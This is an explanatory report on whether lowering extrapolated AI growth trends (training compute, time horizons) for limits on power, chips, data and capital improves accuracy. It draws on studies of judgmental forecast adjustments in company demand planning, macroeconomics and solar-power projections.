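# Adjusting AI trend forecasts for limits on power, chips, data and capital

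## Trend forecasts, limits and how an adjustment is scored

Many of the quantities people use to track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. These include spending on training and training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Since 2025 forecasters have also followed the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The simplest forecast of such a series is the *unadjusted trend*, which fits a growth rate to past data and carries it forward with no change by an analyst.

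An extrapolated trend can soon look implausible. A quantity that grows fourfold each year is about a thousand times larger after five years, and someone has to supply the electricity, chips, data and money used to train a model. In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. It added that cost and physics would eventually limit the growth, and that past trends could not show how long it would last. So forecasters often lower the trend line ahead of an expected shortage. The adjusted forecast may turn out closer to the actual figure than the unadjusted one, or further from it.

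### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by a constant factor traces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The supplement to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a standard recipe. Convert each date to a number of days since the start of the series, take the logarithm of the quantity, and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is the growth rate. With natural logarithms and a slope of b per day,

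doubling time = ln 2 / b

where the doubling time is the time a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. For 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024, the recipe gives training compute a doubling time of 5.3 months, or about 4.8x a year. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms, and the 95% interval runs only from 5.1 to 5.5 months. Even so, after five years the two ends of that interval are a factor of 1.8 apart (growth of roughly 1,900-fold against 3,500-fold). And the interval covers uncertainty about the slope only, on the assumption that the growth rate stays what it was.

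### One series, several trends

Choosing which models to include in a trend takes judgment, and the choice affects the estimated growth rate. For 2016 to 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) separated unusually large models from the rest. Compute doubled about every 6 months for the regular models and every 10 to 12 months for the large ones, depending on where the line between the two groups was drawn. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 6 months, but only about 44-fold if it doubles every 11 months. Spending estimates also depend on which models are included. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that training costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate rises to 2.9x without the models trained on TPUs, Google's in-house chips, whose costs are harder to estimate.

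The fitting window can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, gave three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on the year the fit begins. The growth figures here are calculated from those doubling times.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 13x |
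| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 48x |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 300x |

A trend fitted to a long period averages over good and bad years, while one fitted to a short period picks up a change of pace sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave reasons to think that recent data predict better than data from before 2024. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data made the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. The trend also depends on which tasks are used for testing. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

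Then there is the starting point, since a regression line rarely passes through the latest observation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the series instead of fading. The forecast starts from the last observation, y(t), and adds the average yearly change, μ, for each of the τ years ahead:

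forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ

If the last observation is twice the value of the regression line, this forecast stays twice as high as the regression forecast in every later year, given the same slope. Farmer and Lafond tested their version on 53 technologies by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. On average it was more accurate than the regression line, especially over short horizons. They also worked out that when the growth rate is estimated from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in logarithms, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. With m = 5, their usual choice, the typical error five years ahead is nearly three times the typical error one year ahead.

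Extending a trend as a straight line is itself a choice. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, fitted three curves to the same points. The exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale, had an R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.87. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, had 0.82, and a curve with constant yearly increments had 0.46. These values are enough to reject constant increments, but they barely separate the exponential from the hyperbola, even though those two imply very different futures. The researchers preferred the exponential partly because the hyperbola's date of infinity shifted widely whenever they resampled the data.

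The trend is a family of forecasts, and an adjustment can look good or bad depending on which of them it is compared with. A forecast of 30-fold growth in the time horizon over two years is well below the forecast from METR's shortest window but above the one from its longest. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a very large review of the field, warn that the choice of competitors, data or accuracy measure in a test may exaggerate a new method's benefits, and they ask for comparison with several benchmarks, including simple ones. For AI trends, a fair baseline is one that somebody could have computed from the data available on the day of the forecast. Where several baselines qualify, a verdict that holds against only one of them is weak.

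### From a limit to a lower forecast

A *judgmental adjustment* is a change a person makes to a statistical forecast using information the model does not contain. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, advises people to adjust only when they have important information of this kind, and says practitioners often ignore this advice. It warns forecasters against correcting for patterns they think the model missed, because they tend to see patterns in noise.

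A *constraint-based adjustment* is a judgmental adjustment justified by a physical or economic limit, such as power, chips, data or capital. These limits seem to be the right sort of information to base an adjustment on, because a line fitted to past training compute includes no information about next year's chip production or how much money investors can provide.

To adjust a forecast for a limit, the analyst first estimates how much of the scarce input will be available and converts that supply into a *ceiling*, the highest value the limit would allow by a given date. The analyst then works out when the trend reaches the ceiling and chooses a growth rate for the years after that. If several inputs are scarce, the limit that the trend reaches first is the *binding constraint*, and it sets the ceiling.

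*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on training compute, works through the whole procedure with money as the scarce input. At the current pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post considers borderline plausible. The cost would reach $770 billion in 2030, which probably cannot happen unless AI has passed enough capability thresholds by then. Funding therefore stops growing around 2028. Until then, compute grows 3.55x a year. Afterwards it grows only 1.4x a year, as computation gets cheaper, so repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

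How wrong can such a date be? An error in the height of the ceiling does less damage than one might expect. With a doubling time of six months, an analyst who puts the ceiling at half its true value predicts the collision only six months too early. Growth of the ceiling itself is another matter. If the trend grows by a factor g each year and the ceiling by a factor h, then

years until they meet = ln(ceiling today / value today) / ln(g / h)

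If a trend grows 4x a year and the ceiling is 16 times today's value, the trend reaches the ceiling in two years. If new supply doubles the ceiling every year, the trend takes four years to reach it, so an analyst who overlooks new supply predicts the date two years too early.

Analysts need a separate theory to set the growth rate after a trend reaches a limit. *Slowdown After 2028* bases that rate on the falling price of computation, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Petropoulos and colleagues list double counting among the ways in which adjustments do damage. If a chip shortage already slowed the series during the period used to fit the trend, the fitted growth rate includes that slowdown, and an analyst who lowers the forecast for the same shortage counts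 it twice.

Some forecasters skip the supply estimate and infer the ceiling from the data by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises and then levels off. In the same review, Theodore Modis cautions that a fitted S curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He recommends trying several fits and, where there is good justification, favouring the one with the highest ceiling.

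### Ceilings, feasibility estimates and forecasts

A *feasibility estimate* describes what could be done by a given date, while a forecast describes what will be done. People easily confuse the two, and a ceiling adds to the confusion because it is also a number for a given year.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, is an example of a feasibility estimate. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, and that power will likely be the first limit developers reach, followed by chip manufacturing. According to the study, whether developers carry out runs that large depends on their willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

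If the largest training run of 2030 uses a tenth of that amount, a forecast of 2 × 10^29 will have been ten times too high. The feasibility estimate may still be correct, since developers may have had the power and the chips but preferred to spend less. A ceiling of 2 × 10^29 would also hold, because only a higher outcome would refute it. An analyst who sets ceilings absurdly high will therefore never be proved wrong.

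Only the forecast has a directly measurable error. A ceiling becomes a forecast if we assume that developers will build right up to it, but the score then tests that assumption as well as the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that continued growth to 2030 is both feasible and likely. Outcomes can count for or against only the claim that it is likely.

Forecasts can also go wrong when forecasters confuse them with targets. The OTexts chapter describes Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee, whose published long-run forecasts of domestic travel were repeatedly too optimistic, and raises the possibility that the committee had made this mistake. Estimates of AI supply run the same risk when they start from chip manufacturers' expansion plans, as Epoch AI's 2024 study partly did.

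### The scoring rule

AI series span many powers of ten, so it makes sense to measure errors as ratios. The *log error* is the base-10 logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome:

log error = log₁₀(forecast / outcome)

A perfect forecast has a log error of 0. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high, −1 means it was ten times too low, and 0.30 means it was about twice the actual value. Percentage errors would treat overestimates and underestimates unequally, since a forecast ten times too high is off by 900% and one ten times too low is off by only 90%. Farmer and Lafond also use log errors, but with natural logarithms and the opposite sign.

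The second ingredient comes from business forecasting. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defined forecast value added as the change in a measure of forecasting performance that one step of the process, or one participant, is responsible for. In his illustration a naive forecast has an average error of 50%, a statistical model brings it down to 40%, and management's changes push it back up to 42%. The model has added 10 points of value and the managers have taken away 2. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, use the term for the managers' step alone, the improvement in accuracy from modifying a statistical forecast by judgment. With log errors, the definition becomes

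forecast value added = |log error of the unadjusted trend| − |log error of the adjusted forecast|

A positive value means that the adjustment helped. Gilliland's usual naive forecast is "no change", which would be far too weak a benchmark here, because almost any forecast of a fast-growing series beats it.

A hypothetical series stands at 1 today and has been growing 4x a year. If that trend continues, the series will reach 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 after three years. An analyst expects a power shortage to limit growth to 2.5x a year after the first year, so the adjusted forecast is 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25.

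| Outcome | Log error of the trend (64) | Log error of the adjusted forecast (25) | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.33 | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| 40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 50 | +0.11 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 80 | −0.10 | −0.51 | −0.41 |

Lowering the forecast from 64 to 25 helps if the outcome is below 40, the geometric mean of the two forecasts, so it helps at 30. If the outcome is 50, the analyst was right that growth would slow but cut the forecast too much, and the plain trend was closer. An outcome of 80 makes this a *wrong-sided adjustment*, a change that moves the forecast down when it should have gone up, or the reverse. The size of the adjustment also limits the score, so the analyst can gain or lose at most log₁₀(64/25), or about 0.41.

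One such score proves little, because chance can strongly affect the result. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated random yearly shocks to cost of about 0.24 in natural logarithms, which accumulate to a factor of about 1.5 over three years. With shocks of that size, a hypothetical series heading for 40 could easily end near 60 or near 27, and whether the reasoning behind an adjustment looked good would depend on which happened. Farmer and Lafond found larger shocks in technologies that improve faster, so AI series, which grow faster than transistor costs fell, may well be noisier. Gilliland likewise warns that small differences in value added can be due to chance. Statistical tests can assess whether one forecaster beats another, but they rely on averages over many forecasts, and forecasts of AI growth are few and mostly concern the same few years.

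An analyst can also be right about a limit but wrong about its date. Suppose the power shortage in the invented series cuts growth to 2.5x a year, as the analyst forecast, but arrives a year late. The series then runs 4, 16, 40, and the value added is zero. If the shortage is two years late, the outcome is 64, the plain trend is exactly right, and the adjustment scores −0.41. Sometimes the warning causes the delay. Petropoulos and colleagues discuss self-negating forecasts, in which people act on a forecast and so change the outcome. A power company that expects a shortage may build more plants, and the shortage then comes later than forecast or not at all.

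## Company demand forecasts: when planners' changes helped

A single adjusted forecast can be more or less accurate than the plain trend by luck, so a fair test of adjusting needs a great many of them. Manufacturers and retailers make thousands. Every week or month, software forecasts each product's sales, planners change some of the forecasts, and the actual sales are known soon afterwards. A researcher with all three figures can check whether each change made the forecast more accurate.

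### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

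*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working-paper version of the study, describes a similar routine at all four companies. Software extrapolated past sales, mostly with variants of exponential smoothing, which averages past figures and gives the latest ones the most weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to discuss promotions, prices, weather and stocks, and agreed a final forecast. The study covered only forecasts for one period ahead, which was a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer.

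Planners were keen to change forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that they changed 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at the food manufacturer. That average almost certainly excludes the retailer, whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed about 8% of them. The retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts in the working paper's data, and the share changed across all four companies was only 19%. Many of the changes were tiny. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and accept the later ones as they are.

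At the companies other than the retailer, planners' changes lowered the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. This error is the average gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of sales. The working paper's figures for the manufacturers show where the reduction came from.

| Planners' change | Number | Mean error before and after | Median error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
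| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% |

Upward changes raised the mean error by 10.5 points, and downward changes cut it by 20.3. Weighted by the number of changes of each kind, the net effect was a reduction of 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward changes would have increased the reduction to more than 20 points. Judging by the table, that figure covers only the downward changes. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, a ban would have reduced the error by about 9 points.

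The manufacturers' planners also picked the right direction more often when they made larger changes. Upward changes larger than the median were in the right direction 74% of the time, against 55% for smaller ones. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have good information. Small changes are often tweaks or hedges.

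### Why upward changes did badly

The manufacturers' planners raised a forecast that was already too high in 34% of their upward changes and lowered one that was already too low in 28% of their downward changes. That six-point gap is too small to explain why upward and downward changes had such different effects on the mean error.

Part of the reason is that planners overshot when they raised forecasts. These forecasts were typically about 10% below actual sales before the change and about 9% above them afterwards, so the planners were right to raise them but did so by roughly twice as much as needed. When they lowered a forecast, it typically went from 14% too high to 2% too low.

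Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, measure this with a ratio:

β = (final forecast − statistical forecast) / (outcome − statistical forecast)

A negative β means the planner changed the forecast in the wrong direction. If β is between 0 and 1, the change was in the right direction but too small, which always makes the forecast more accurate. If β is above 1, the change was too large, and if it is above 2, the statistical forecast was closer to actual demand. About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, a third were too small and a third were too large.

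The ratio can also be calculated with logarithms. The earlier example of a power shortage had a trend forecast of 64, an adjusted forecast of 25 and an outcome of 50, which gives a β of about 3.8, far above the break-even point of 2.

The error measure also explains some of the difference. Percentage errors weigh overestimates more heavily, so a few extreme overestimates can dominate the mean. Raising forecasts risks creating these overestimates, and lowering forecasts tends to remove them. The medians, which extreme cases barely affect, improved by 2.6 points for upward changes and 5.0 for downward ones. With log errors, downward changes would probably still help more, but by less than the means suggest.

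Fildes and Goodwin blame the remaining bias on optimism. Planners overestimated what a promotion or price cut would do, and enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged them. A test in the working paper did not support bad timing as an alternative explanation, in which a promotion might raise sales a month later than the planner expected. If timing were the problem, one wrong-sided change should seldom follow another. But 33% of the manufacturers' changes in the month after a wrong-sided change were also wrong-sided, and among upward changes the figure was 43%. An AI analyst whose predicted shortage fails to appear may also be tempted to call the forecast early rather than wrong.

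### The retailer's stock levels

At the retailer, planners' upward changes raised the mean error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of these changes were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than expected sales, because they needed to decide how much stock to hold. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out, and everyone would call 550 the forecast.

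A stock level of 550 could have been sensible, but the retailer had no way of knowing. It had never worked out how often it could accept running out, or checked whether the changes left it with too much stock. Other managers could also easily mistake 550 for expected sales and plan around it.

People make this mistake even when they are told to forecast the most likely value. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier laboratory experiments in which participants had clear instructions to do so and earned more for smaller errors. Targets for keeping goods in stock still pulled their forecasts away from the most likely value. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high stock targets led to more overestimation during promotions. An AI analyst who publishes a feasibility estimate as a forecast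 makes much the same mistake.

The retailer's results also show that an adjustment can look better than it is when the original forecast is poor. Planners' downward changes cut the software forecast's mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but a naive forecast that simply repeated the latest sales figure would have had an error of 24.5% on the same items.

### What the planners knew

In 2025, Fildes and colleagues pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in a common way. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and the results varied widely between datasets. In this wider set of data, as in the original four companies, upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones.

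In the pooled data, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, although having such information is the usual defence of adjusting. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. A large error in the previous forecast, for example, can prompt a change, according to a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024).

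The defence is still sound in principle. In an old example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a model predicts who will go to the cinema. However good the model is on average, someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg can safely overrule it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) lists knowledge of a supply shortage among the business equivalents, and analysts of AI trends claim to have something close to this. Such knowledge justifies overruling the model only if the model does not already account for the shortage.

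In the laboratory, people use extra information, but not very well. Feddersen describes an experiment in which participants forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach using temperature data. They paid more attention to the temperatures when these were more predictive, but never gave them the right weight and did not improve with practice. In another experiment, participants kept acting on rumours that were correct only 62.5% of the time and indicated a direction but not a size. Warnings about AI bottlenecks are often similar, in that it may be clear that transformers or chips are scarce but not how much the scarcity will slow growth.

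All this makes it harder to tell why downward changes helped. The planners may have known about lost customers or rival products, or they may just have trimmed the software's most extravagant forecasts, which takes far less knowledge. The working paper gives some support to the second explanation, because much of the improvement from downward changes came from reducing extreme errors in the software's forecasts.

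*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Letting merchants override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with full automation. The merchants may have known something useful about demand, but higher profits do not show that their forecasts were more accurate. Running out of some parts costs a shop more than overstocking others, so a merchant who allows for this can earn more even with a less accurate forecast.

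### Adjustments by economists

A planner may look after hundreds of products, each with erratic sales. National output and inflation resemble AI trends more closely than product sales do, because there are only a few series and each combines the activity of many firms. Economists have long adjusted their models' forecasts by hand.

*Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared three models that ran mechanically with four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. A second comparison used the same models with and without human changes, and again the changes helped more often than not. Both results had important exceptions. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (Pedersen, 2024) reports that other early studies mostly agreed, although one found that forecasters tended to adjust too much.

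Pedersen's own results are much less favourable. He examined economists' estimates of US growth for the quarter just ended, from 2000 to 2022, and treated each economist's distance from the median estimate as that person's judgment. Judgment improved accuracy for fewer than a third of them. But the median is a demanding baseline, since it combines many models and already includes everybody's judgment. An economist could improve on a mechanical model and still be less accurate than the median. Pedersen's finding suggests that one analyst's adjusted estimate is usually less accurate than the median of many, but it does not overturn the older findings, which used unadjusted models as the baseline.

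He also found that economists whose estimates of the first official growth figure were below the median tended to be below it for the two revisions as well. In AI forecasting, where a few analysts publish repeatedly, several pessimistic forecasts may likewise reflect one person's habit more than separate pieces of evidence.

These comparisons also provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Pedersen cites a 2021 study by Galvão and colleagues in which judgment tended to help at short horizons and in times of high uncertainty. Feddersen reports on company earnings, which analysts forecast further ahead, and finds that adjustments made forecasts 54% more extreme on average at one year and 117% more extreme at two. If AI analysts behave similarly, their adjustments will get worse the further ahead they forecast, and the limits are expected to take effect mostly in those later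 years.

### Remedies

The planners' errors followed patterns, so it should be possible to correct some of them. In the 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues tried four remedies. They used about the first 80% of each company's record to estimate the values the remedies needed, then tested the remedies on the rest. The table gives mean errors in the test period for the manufacturers.

| Forecast | Upward changes | Downward changes |
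|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Planners' final forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of software and planners | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Without the smaller half of the changes | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Without half of the wrong-sided changes | 35.0% | 28.6% |
| Reweighted by a regression | 32.9% | 28.6% |

Averaging the planners' forecast with the software's halves every change. That helped with upward changes, which were often far too large, but not with downward changes, many of which were already too small. The 49.3% in the table looks wrong, though, because an average of two forecasts cannot have a larger mean error than the average of their two mean errors, here 41.2%, unless the rows cover different forecasts. The researchers removed some extreme errors before averaging the rest, which may have distorted the figure. When they ranked the methods company by company, averaging the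 two forecasts still did worse than the planners on downward changes.

Barring small changes made the forecasts worse for both upward and downward changes, even though small changes were the ones most often in the wrong direction. The worst upward changes were large, so the ban left them in place. The ban also removed many small downward changes that were in the right direction but didn't go far enough. Fildes and Goodwin's advice to avoid small changes is best read as a way to save time.

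No company could actually remove half of its wrong-sided changes, because that requires knowing the outcome in advance. The row only shows how much doing so would reduce error, about 7 points for upward changes.

The regression worked best overall. It used past results to estimate how much weight to give the software forecast and the planners' market information, separately for upward and downward changes, and applied those weights to new forecasts. For the manufacturers' upward changes, this did little more than return the mean error to the level of the software forecast. At the retailer, it cut the error on upward changes from 47.7% to 27.4%. Later work also supports correcting planners' changes. Fildes and colleagues report that a debiasing procedure, which corrects for the planners' systematic errors, was effective on the pooled data. van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to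 Judgmental Forecasting*, describes research by Brau and colleagues on a similar method, in which a person adjusts the forecast and a machine then corrects the bias in the adjustment. It beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most field tests.

A correction of this kind needs a long record of past changes and outcomes, which AI forecasters lack but could start keeping. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to write down the reasons for their changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a notes facility, but their planners still could not use their notes to explain their changes. Neither study tested whether written reasons improve accuracy. The case for them is that they let people learn from a bad forecast and may discourage changes made without good reason.

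Another common suggestion is to break the judgment into parts. Nigel Harvey recommends this in *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, a special feature in the forecasting journal Foresight, along with asking more than one person to estimate the size of a change. Estimating each influence separately also makes double counting easier to notice. AI analysts already work this way when they set separate limits for power, chips and data.

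The method can backfire, though. Feddersen gave participants Walmart sales forecasts and showed some of them the components, such as the trend and the weekly cycle. Seeing the components reduced harmful changes, but participants who could change each component separately did worst. The participants were online workers with little training, so an expert might do better, but a detailed model of limits gives its author more chances to make mistakes.

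Averaging the trend forecast with the analysts' adjusted forecast is the only remedy an AI forecaster can use today, because it needs no track record. The geometric mean is the natural average for quantities that grow by a constant factor. Averaging should help if analysts cut the trend forecast too much, and hurt if they cut it too little.

### From product sales to AI trends

Lowering an AI trend forecast for a shortage of power or chips is a large downward change, the kind with the best record in company demand forecasting. But that record may depend on things about demand planners that are not true of analysts who forecast AI trends, so we can't conclude from it that such changes will usually help AI forecasts.

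Planners generally hoped for high sales, so one who cut a forecast was going against that hope and against colleagues in marketing, and probably had a good reason. It is much less clear which way AI analysts lean. According to Feddersen's review, people who extend a trend by hand tend to flatten it, and they are notoriously bad at grasping exponential growth but understand diminishing returns easily. For someone with those habits, lowering the trend is the comfortable choice. In that case, the planners' record is a reason to be wary of changes that suit the forecaster's inclinations, which for AI may be the downward ones. But some AI analysts work for companies that need investors to believe in growth, and they may lean towards optimism as the planners did.

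The size of a change also shows less about the forecaster's confidence when the forecast runs several years ahead. A planner had to decide to make a large change, and risked some embarrassment by making it. In a multi-year forecast, a small doubt about the growth rate can produce a large change. Cutting growth from 4x to 3x a year lowers the forecast by 25% after one year, 58% after three and 76% after five. The manufacturers' median downward change was 14%. A 76% cut might therefore reflect no more confidence than a planner's small change, so its size is not a reason to trust it.

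In the working paper, Fildes and colleagues also sorted changes by whether they followed the latest movement in sales or went against it. Changes that followed it reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and 12.1 points after a fall, while changes that went against it made little difference. Lowering a rising AI trend goes against the movement, so this evidence suggests it would help little, even though it is a downward change. The comparison is rough because the latest movement in monthly sales is mostly noise, while AI trends have lasted for years. If anything, though, lowering a forecast should be less likely to help when the trend has been long and steady.

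The biggest difference from AI forecasting may be the time horizon. The planners in the four-company study forecast demand for the next month or week, and usually knew about a specific event such as a promotion. A limit on AI growth lies years away, so companies have time to build power stations, buy other chips or find more money. Expert forecasts of energy technology are a closer match in this respect.

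The company studies provide a pattern to compare with the AI cases. When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, sales were below the lowered forecast 47% of the time, between it and the software's forecast 25% of the time, and above both 28% of the time. If AI analysts are like the planners, their cuts will most often be too small, and outcomes will fall below the adjusted forecast. If they underestimate exponential growth, most outcomes will be above the adjusted forecast, and many will also exceed the unadjusted trend.

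## Solar power, transistors and data-centre electricity: earlier expert and trend forecasts

Unlike company planners, forecasters of energy and computing have published figures for ten or twenty years ahead, and many of those years have passed. Anyone could have extended the past trends in solar power, transistors and data-centre electricity, but specialists in each field had reasons to expect something different.

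### Expert surveys and simple models of energy costs

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a best estimate of a future quantity and a range around it. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took such estimates for six energy technologies, produced other forecasts with simple models, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers works.

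The models contain no engineering. Some follow Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, every time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost after n doublings = cost today × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Others follow a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give much the same forecast.

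Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Ranges in this kind of work are often too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence.

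But for five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than either method had forecast. Together, the two counts mean that for at least four technologies, the experts expected slower progress than the models did, and actual progress was faster than both forecasts. For those technologies, replacing the model's forecast with the experts' would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies, social forces and market forces. The models did not include information about this change either, and their forecasts were closer mainly because those forecasts were less cautious. The six technologies benefited from many of the same policies, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

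Experts overestimated the future cost of wind power, and a trend forecast would have done the same. Specialists surveyed in 2015 gave a low-cost estimate, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall below it. By 2019–20 costs had done so, according to a technical brief from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. The learning rate for onshore wind over those five years was 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-run rate, so a forecaster who applied the long-run rate would also have overestimated costs. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that a repeat of the survey in 2020 produced forecasts 50% below the earlier ones.

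Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than when asked to estimate its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customising each project needs. The researchers then convert the ratings into a learning rate using the record of similar technologies. They tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Those costs were already known when they ran the test, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Similarly, an AI forecaster might ask a power engineer how long a substation takes to build, but estimate the growth rate of training compute from past data.

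### Solar additions

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that projects how much solar power the world will install. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra compares these projections with actual installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* explains that annual installations grew rapidly, while the IEA's main scenario held them at the level of the year it was written. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and again projected no growth.

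According to an article carried by Pulse Ghana, the IEA projected in early 2016 that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year from then on. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* reports additions of about 40 GW in 2013 and almost 50 GW in 2014, and cites a late forecast of around 70 GW for 2016. Continuing 2014's growth of about 25% would have given 78 GW for 2016. Measured against the 70 GW forecast, the base-10 log error is +0.05 for this trend and −0.15 for the IEA's projection. The IEA's forecast value added is therefore −0.10, meaning its projection was less accurate than the trend.

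One year's growth is a weak basis for a forecast, and the error is small because the projection covered the year that had just begun. The gap widens quickly over longer periods. If additions grow by 25% a year, after ten years they are about nine times as large as a flat projection. Yet pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the IEA's 2018 edition had solar additions declining to 90 GW a year by 2035.

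The IEA's scenario only works out what follows from policies that governments have adopted or announced, but the agency's medium-term market reports are forecasts, and they showed the same flat additions. The IEA therefore could not fairly defend the scenario by saying that it is not a forecast. The world added a record 153 GW of renewable power of all kinds in 2015, and the IEA then forecast 148, 134 and 131 GW for the next three years. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found the same flat forecasts in earlier reports, although additions kept climbing.

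According to Energi og Klima, the IEA's solar forecasts were too low because they assumed costs that were too high and left out learning. High costs implied that few people would install panels, but each round of installation made panels cheaper, which brought in more buyers. In the terms used for AI limits, the IEA treated the current year's additions as roughly a ceiling on future annual additions, which instead rose every year.

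*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) fitted a trend to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. It forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for household systems in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. More expensive materials had raised costs just before the forecast, but the method treated the rise as temporary because it projected from the long-run trend line instead of the latest figures. The IEA, by contrast, updated its starting point every year but expected no growth.

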